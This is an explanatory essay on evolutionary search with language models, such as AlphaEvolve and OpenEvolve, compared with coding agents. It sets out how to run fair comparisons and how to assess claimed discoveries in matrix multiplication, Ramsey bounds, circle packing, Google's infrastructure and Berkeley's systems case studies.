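A coding agent can plan a program, run it, read the errors and revise it many times in one session. This covers much of what the evolutionary loop does for a model that answers one prompt at a time, so a user might reasonably give the whole budget to one agent and drop the population.

Some evidence comes from research on formal proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlphaProof Nexus, which searches for proofs that the Lean proof checker accepts. Its most elaborate version uses an evolutionary algorithm to coordinate several agents, which can also call on AlphaProof, a system trained to prove competition problems. This version solved 9 of 353 problems posed by Paul Erdős, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a few hundred dollars per problem.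 If each of the 353 attempts cost $300, the total would be nearly $12,000 for each problem solved.

Gideoni and colleagues report that the same study found a very simple pipeline to be competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding such proofs. They take this as a sign that their own results also hold at budgets of hundreds of dollars. That is possible, but searching for a proof gives much less partial progress to select on than searching for a circle packing does, so the result may not carry over to problems with a smoother score.

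In experiments by Ishibashi and colleagues, Vesper's agents found a better circle packing than OpenEvolve, using the same model and far fewer programs. This suggests that agents are a better source of new programs than single prompts. But Vesper still selects parents, so the experiments don't show whether its agents need a population.

Other systems combine the two approaches. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports a task on which evolution alone raised the score only from 0.791 to 0.797 in 100 iterations. The results improved clearly after the researchers added agents that search the literature for ideas and debug code. The problem was apparently a shortage of good ideas, which a better selection rule would not have supplied.

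There is also some older evidence against relying on an agent alone. In a 2024 comparison that Gideoni and colleagues cite, AIDE did better on Kaggle competitions than OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent. Agents have since improved so much that this result may no longer hold.

None of these experiments compares one long agent session with a population of agents at the same cost. Like any hill climber, a single session may spend all its time refining a poor initial approach. Running several separate sessions would reduce that risk without any evolutionary machinery. It seems sensible to try that first, and to add a population only if the sessions stall and could use one another's results.

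### Why the results differ

A simple model explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a good program needs several ideas, and a language model includes each one with a fixed probability, independently of the rest. Independent sampling succeeds only when one program contains all of them, while a step-by-step search can add them one at a time, provided that each addition raises the score and the search keeps it.

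| Chance of each idea | Ideas needed | Average attempts, independent sampling | Average attempts, step by step | Chance that 2,000 independent samples succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 125 | 15 | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 8 | 390,625 | 40 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 8 | 256 | 16 | Over 99.9% |

With three ideas, the step-by-step search is eight times as efficient, but the two methods would tie on final score after 2,000 programs. With eight ideas, independent sampling almost always fails. With a stronger model that includes each idea half the time, the methods tie again. Evolution's advantage therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the model used, and it can disappear when a better model comes out.

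This fits the main results reasonably well. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari used a small model on an unfamiliar task, and evolution won with only 64 programs. Gideoni and colleagues used a much stronger model, often on problems where it could combine well-known techniques, and the methods performed similarly. But general strength isn't enough, because in the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, independent samples from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were no better than those from much smaller models.

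The formulation of a problem also affects how much evolution can help. In the nine mathematical problems, each program could run for up to five minutes, long enough for an ordinary optimiser to try a huge number of answers. Even a mediocre program can produce an excellent packing that way. The network programs had to make each decision from a rule, so the quality of the code mattered more.

There is good evidence that building on earlier programs helps, particularly on hard problems, but much weaker evidence that populations, islands and adaptive selection improve on a simple way of doing so, at least for budgets of up to about $20. They might help more with larger budgets, because a longer search has more time to get stuck, but the only evidence on this comes from proofs and AlphaEvolve's own tests.

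### A fair comparison

A user can test whether the machinery helps on a particular problem by running four methods, each adding something to the one before.

| Method | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Independent sampling | – |
| Sequential conditioned sampling | Earlier programs in the prompt, chosen at random |
| Revising the best program so far | Selection by score |
| The full evolutionary system | A population, islands and everything else |

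If a coding agent is available, it should be included as a fifth method, with the same total budget as each of the others, split over one or more sessions. The comparison needs the following rules.

1. Use the same model for every method, with the same limit on how long it can think. If the full system mixes several models, let the baselines use the same mixture or the best one.
2. Give every method the same task description, hints and starting program. A starting program can contain information that the description lacks, so the baselines should see its code too.
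3. Keep the formulation and the evaluator the same, including the time limit for each program.
4. Fix the budget in whichever resource is actually scarce, such as money, evaluations or hours, and report the other two. Count failed programs and any extra model calls for reviewing, summarising or comparing programs.
5. Spend similar effort on tuning each method, and tune on different problems from the ones in the comparison.
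6. Decide on the number of runs in advance and report all of them.
7. Score the final programs on tests that no method has used, or with a second evaluator if the problem has only one case.

Three runs of each method are rarely enough for a reliable comparison. If one method succeeds in all ten of its runs and another in three of ten, chance would produce a difference that large only about 0.3% of the time. If one succeeds in all five of its runs and the other in two of five, the figure is 17%. For numerical scores, a comparison would need about 18 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one between evolution and independent sampling in the network study.

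Comparing four methods with ten runs each costs $800 per problem at $20 per run. That is a lot for a single search, but reasonable for a team that plans to use one system for months. Independent sampling can reduce the total, because one large batch of samples gives estimates for every smaller budget.

Averages can hide how runs differ, so it helps to report the chance that one run of method A beats one run of method B, counting a tie as half. In the network study, if scores follow a bell curve, the averages and standard deviations imply that one run of evolution from scratch would beat one run of independent sampling about 75% of the time. That figure may be more useful than the average gain to a user who can do only one run.

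For tasks that either succeed or fail, such as proofs, comparisons have to include the cost of failures. *h1* (2026) compares another theorem prover with AlphaProof Nexus on six Erdős problems, with the same dollar limit per attempt on every problem. It reports the failure rate and the average cost of a success and, for its own system, the average spending with failures included. Including failures can change a comparison greatly. Suppose method A succeeds nine times in ten at $100 a time, method B succeeds once in ten at $50, and every failure costs $300. Counting only successes, B costs half as much as A. With failures included, A costs about $133 per success and B costs $2,750.

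## Judging a claimed discovery

Comparing search methods fairly takes many runs, but a claimed discovery is usually a single result that someone picked because it was good. Five questions help readers judge it.

1. Can someone outside the project check the result?
2. Is it new, and under what assumptions?
3. How large is the gain, and compared with what?
4. How much did people contribute?
5. Does it hold outside the evaluator that scored it?

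### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method needs 64, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks, and again for each product of two blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

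The saving matters when the entries are large blocks, because each multiplication is then a matrix multiplication that the same method can carry out. For matrices with $4^k$ rows, this takes $48^k$ multiplications of single numbers instead of $49^k$, which is about 12% fewer for 4,096 rows.

Anyone can check the method. Each of the 48 products multiplies a weighted sum of entries from one matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the other. Expanding them all gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients, and each must have the right value. Novikov and colleagues rounded the weights to whole or half numbers before publishing them, so rounding error can't hide a mistake.

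Whether it is new depends on the assumptions. Methods with 48 or fewer multiplications already existed for numbers that give the same product in either order. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd used the identity

$$a_1b_1+a_2b_2=(a_1+b_2)(a_2+b_1)-a_1a_2-b_1b_2 .$$

Each of the 16 entries needs two products of the first kind, which makes 32. The terms $a_1a_2$ depend only on a row and the terms $b_1b_2$ only on a column, so the method can compute each once and reuse it, which adds 16 for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970. For 3×3 matrices, *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) needs 21 multiplications under the same assumption, while the best method without it needs 23. But the identity requires $b_2a_2=a_2b_2$, which generally fails when the entries are blocks, so these methods can't be used recursively. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote.

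AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, found a recursive method with 47 multiplications, but the method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

AlphaEvolve's method also has a restriction, because it uses complex numbers. It gives correct answers for real matrices, but the steps in between are complex, and one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed this restriction. For any invertible matrices $U$, $V$ and $W$,

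$$AB=U\,\big[(U^{-1}AV)(V^{-1}BW)\big]\,W^{-1},$$

so applying AlphaEvolve's method inside the square brackets gives another method with 48 multiplications and different weights. They found matrices that turn all the weights into fractions. The result works in any number system that allows halving.

| Method | Multiplications | Where it works | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen, used twice | 49 | Everywhere | Yes |
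| Winograd | 48 | Only where order doesn't matter | No |
| Waksman | 46 | Only where order doesn't matter and halving is possible | No |
| AlphaTensor | 47 | Only where 1 + 1 = 0 | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
| Dumas and colleagues | 48 | Wherever halving is possible | Yes |

AlphaEvolve's method improves on Strassen's for recursive use with ordinary numbers. It may not have been the first to do so, since Dumas and colleagues cite an earlier announcement of a similar result.

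The practical gain is much less certain. A computer also has to do the additions, which take about as long as multiplications on modern processors. The first version with fractions needed 315 additions and other simple operations. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, reduced this to 204, compared with 156 for the best version of Strassen's method. With the 48 multiplications, that makes 252 operations for a single pair of 4×4 matrices, while the ordinary method needs 112.

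For large matrices, they give the total number of operations as roughly $7.375\,n^{2.7925}$, compared with $5.727\,n^{2.8074}$ for the method with 49 multiplications. The new method has the smaller exponent, but it needs fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about 24 million rows. Storing one such matrix would take nearly 5 petabytes. Both methods have faster versions that first convert the matrices to another form, and between those versions, the new method could need fewer operations from around 4,500 rows. That estimate leaves out the operations needed for the conversion, which could raise it considerably. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) addresses another practical concern, the rounding errors that build up in fast methods.

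AlphaEvolve started from a standard gradient-based search program and rewrote large parts of it. The published edits show that the starting program already used complex numbers, so people probably made that important choice. For some other matrix sizes, the researchers also added their own ideas to the starting program.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the full results for 54 matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on 38 and improved on it for 14, so it fell short on two. Each improvement saves between one and three multiplications, and the improvements aren't all independent. For example, the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4×4 matrix by a 4×8 matrix fell from 98 to 96 by using the 4×4 method twice.

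Dupont and colleagues are unusually clear about how much they and AlphaEvolve each contributed to their bound on the matrix multiplication exponent. The researchers' reformulation and new optimiser lowered the bound by 0.000097, and AlphaEvolve's changes to that optimiser lowered it by a further 0.000065, or 40% of the total reduction. But AlphaEvolve began where the researchers had stopped, so these figures don't show what either would have achieved alone.

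### Mathematics at scale

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them, improved on it in about 20%, and fell short on the rest. A match can mean that no improvement was possible, since the researchers think many of the known constructions are already optimal. They chose the problems, so the 20% isn't an estimate of how often AlphaEvolve would improve the best known result on a typical open problem.

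The improvements vary a lot in size.

| Problem | Earlier best | AlphaEvolve | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing hexagons into a larger one (lower is better) | 4.000 | 3.942 | 1.5% |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | 1.2% |
| 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.6340 | 2.6358 | 0.07% |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 | 0.0005% |

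The last of these was a genuine record, but TTT-Discover later improved it by 0.000048, which is 24 times the earlier gain. A tiny gain on a numerical bound may mainly show that previous researchers stopped optimising early.

Georgiev and colleagues later applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several. They also describe every case they found where it failed to match the best earlier construction, so their paper is more useful to users than a list of records would be. They concede that human experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with traditional methods.

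Some of the results mattered beyond their numerical values because they gave a mathematician something to explain and build on. AlphaEvolve's constructions for two of the problems led Tao to write new papers.

### Ramsey numbers

Any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. A group of five may include neither, so the Ramsey number $R(3,3)$ is 6. In general, $R(r,s)$ is the smallest $n$ for which every network of $n$ points has $r$ points that are all linked or $s$ points with no links between them. A single network of $n$ points with neither pattern proves that $R(r,s)$ is at least $n+1$.

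In March 2026 a team from Google and Google DeepMind announced five improved lower bounds, which news outlets such as Znews reported. The current version of the paper, *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026), contains nine such bounds.

| Announced in March | Bound | Added later | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R(3,13)$ | 60 → 61 | $R(4,16)$ | 170 → 174 |
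| $R(3,18)$ | 99 → 100 | $R(4,18)$ | 205 → 209 |
| $R(4,13)$ | 138 → 139 | $R(4,19)$ | 213 → 219 |
| $R(4,14)$ | 147 → 148 | $R(4,20)$ | 234 → 237 |
| $R(4,15)$ | 158 → 159 | | |

The researchers have published all nine networks, so anyone can check them without trusting AlphaEvolve or knowing how it works. The networks prove only lower bounds. They don't settle any of the nine numbers, which would also require a proof that no larger network exists.

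People designed the scoring. Each evolved program returns a valid network and, optionally, a larger one with a few violations. The valid network's score is its number of points, doubled if it ties the record and quadrupled if it beats the record. For $R(3,13)$, networks of 58, 59 and 60 points score 58, 118 and 240. The larger network adds at most 0.5 to the score, and adds more the fewer violations it has, so a program that is close to the next size gets partial credit.

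Nagda and colleagues accurately describe AlphaEvolve as a single method that produced search algorithms for all of their results, but each algorithm seems to work only for its own Ramsey number, even when they ran it for a long time on others. Many of the algorithms start from networks that mathematicians already used. For $R(4,13)$, the evolved search and the earlier record both began with the same algebraic structure, then improved it differently. Many earlier researchers published only their networks, not their search algorithms, so it is hard to say how new the evolved ones are. For $R(3,3)$ and $R(3,4)$, the language model recalled known networks, so those two matches are not evidence of how well the search works.

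The results table covers 35 Ramsey numbers, and AlphaEvolve matched or beat the record on every one. The table leaves others blank, including $R(3,12)$, $R(3,14)$ and the famous $R(5,5)$. The researchers don't say whether they tried these and AlphaEvolve fell short, or never tried them, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The researchers also did not test whether a language model could find such networks when asked directly.

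### A gain of 0.023%

Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) describes a coding agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, that repeatedly rewrote its own circle-packing program. For 27 circles, it raised the best known sum of radii from 2.685350, set by D. W. Cantrell in 2011, to 2.685979, an increase of about 0.023%.

The gain of 0.00063 is small but certainly real. It is far larger than any rounding error, and Packomania has accepted the packing as the new record. The gain also comes from a different layout, which makes it more interesting than an equal gain from moving every circle slightly. The old packing had two equal circles on either side of a diagonal, while the new one has a larger circle on the diagonal.

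A record's age is weaker evidence that it is hard to beat. Cognizant's team ran each version of the program 50 times and found that even the first, which cost $2.48 to produce, could reach the new packing. If so little effort was enough, the old record probably stood because few people had tried to beat it.

Spending about $12 more on self-improvement raised the success rate from 10% to 14%. Cognizant presents this as the step that made the agent reliable, but an agent that fails 86% of the time isn't very reliable, and the increase from 5 successes in 50 to 7 in 50 could easily be chance.

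The company reports that the agent only matched the record for 26 circles and fell short for larger numbers, possibly because it had too little computing time. A search that tries many problem sizes has many chances to set a record, so the claim should include how many it tried.

### Google's deployed code

Claims about deployed code are harder to check, because outsiders usually can't run the system. In May 2025 Novikov and colleagues reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve had been in use for over a year and recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. They also reported that AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel (a small, heavily used routine) in Gemini's training by 23% and the FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%, and removed unnecessary parts from a circuit planned for a Google AI chip.

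Judging a gain in one component requires knowing that component's share of the total. The 23% speedup shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, which means that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time. The 0.7% applies to all of Google's data centres, so the smaller figure may well be worth more.

On May 7, 2026, Novikov and colleagues published an impact report with many more figures, including these.

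| Use | Reported result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting DNA sequencing errors | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants | Google, with a supporting statement from the sequencing company PacBio |
| Power grid planning | A model finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% | Google |
| Spanner, Google's database | 20% less extra writing to storage | Google |
| Training a model at Klarna | Twice as fast | Google, about a customer |
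| Routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% better, saving over 15,000 km a year | Google, about a customer |
| Molecular simulation at Schrödinger | About four times as fast | Google, with a supporting statement from the customer |

No outsider appears to have tested any of these figures. Google, which sells AlphaEvolve, describes the list as a collection of the "most significant impact to date", so it probably contains only successes. The report doesn't include the number of projects that failed or the time engineers spent on the ones that worked.

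If 10.4% of the distance is 15,000 km, the total was about 144,000 km a year, or 400 km a day. That is a small operation for a logistics company, so the result probably concerns one site or one kind of trip. The power grid figure compares two versions of Google's model, so it doesn't show how the better version performs against the methods grid operators already use.

The figures may still be accurate. A company has good reasons not to deploy code that slows its data centres, and more than a year in use is a stronger test than any benchmark. But outsiders can't check this evidence the way they can check a list of coordinates.

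### Eleven problems in computer systems

Researchers outside Google have tested the same kind of search on practical code. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 case studies at the University of California, Berkeley, most of which used OpenEvolve. Each search took at most 12 hours and cost no more than $20.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Repairing faulty network measurements | 9% better repairs than the published method |
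| Compressing a model's weights | Similar size, but 14.2% worse at predicting text |
| Copying data between clouds | Matches the published cost |
| Balancing experts across graphics chips | Same balance, 2 times as fast as a private program |
| Placing models on graphics chips | 18.5% cheaper than the published method |
| Reordering tables for a language model | Similar quality, 3.9 times as fast |
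| Ordering database transactions | 20% better than a simple greedy method |
| Using cheap, unreliable cloud computers | 7% higher savings than the published method, on average |
| The same task across several regions | 26% cheaper than the researchers' own baseline |
| Making a language model's attention sparser | 7% better than the published method |
| Coordinating several AI agents | 7% better on a programming benchmark |

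Nine improvements, one tie and one worse result is an impressive record for the price. Cheng and colleagues include the failure, which makes the rest more believable. But the paper gives inconsistent figures for some results. The program for balancing experts is 2 times as fast in the summary table and 5 times as fast in the text. The gain on database transactions is 20% in one place and 34% in another. These differences may come from separate runs or different tests, so the improvements are more certain than their exact sizes.

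The choice of baseline can matter even more. In the task of balancing experts, OpenEvolve started from an open-source program that took 540 milliseconds, while the private program took 19.6. If the evolved program is 5 times as fast as the private one, it takes about 4 milliseconds. Less careful researchers could have compared it with the open-source program and claimed a speed-up of nearly 140 times.

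The times and costs don't include the researchers' work preparing the problem, prompt and evaluator, which took between a few hours and a few days per task. In their survey of 31 doctoral students, designing and evaluating algorithms took up about 42% of the time spent on a research project. The rest includes choosing the problem, building the test framework and writing the paper, none of which the search does.

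Cheng and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what these systems can do, because different students ran the searches without tuning them systematically. That is a fair description of what is possible, but new users may get worse results if they pick a harder problem or stop after one unlucky run.

Most of the case studies also used simulators, so the gains may shrink on real machines. The study of unreliable cloud computers shows how to reduce part of this risk. These computers cost 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones but can become unavailable at any moment, and jobs must still meet their deadlines. OpenEvolve scored programs on 30% of the recorded availability patterns during the search, and the researchers then tested the winner on the full set. The full set seems to include the patterns used in the search, so the 7% may be slightly too high.

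The winning program's strategy also makes sense to a human reader. When a job is behind schedule, the published method takes any cheap computer available, even if the computer soon disappears and the time spent setting it up is wasted. The evolved program tracks how stable the supply has been and waits when the supply looks unreliable, if enough time is left. An engineer can judge whether this strategy would work with another cloud provider before paying to test it there.
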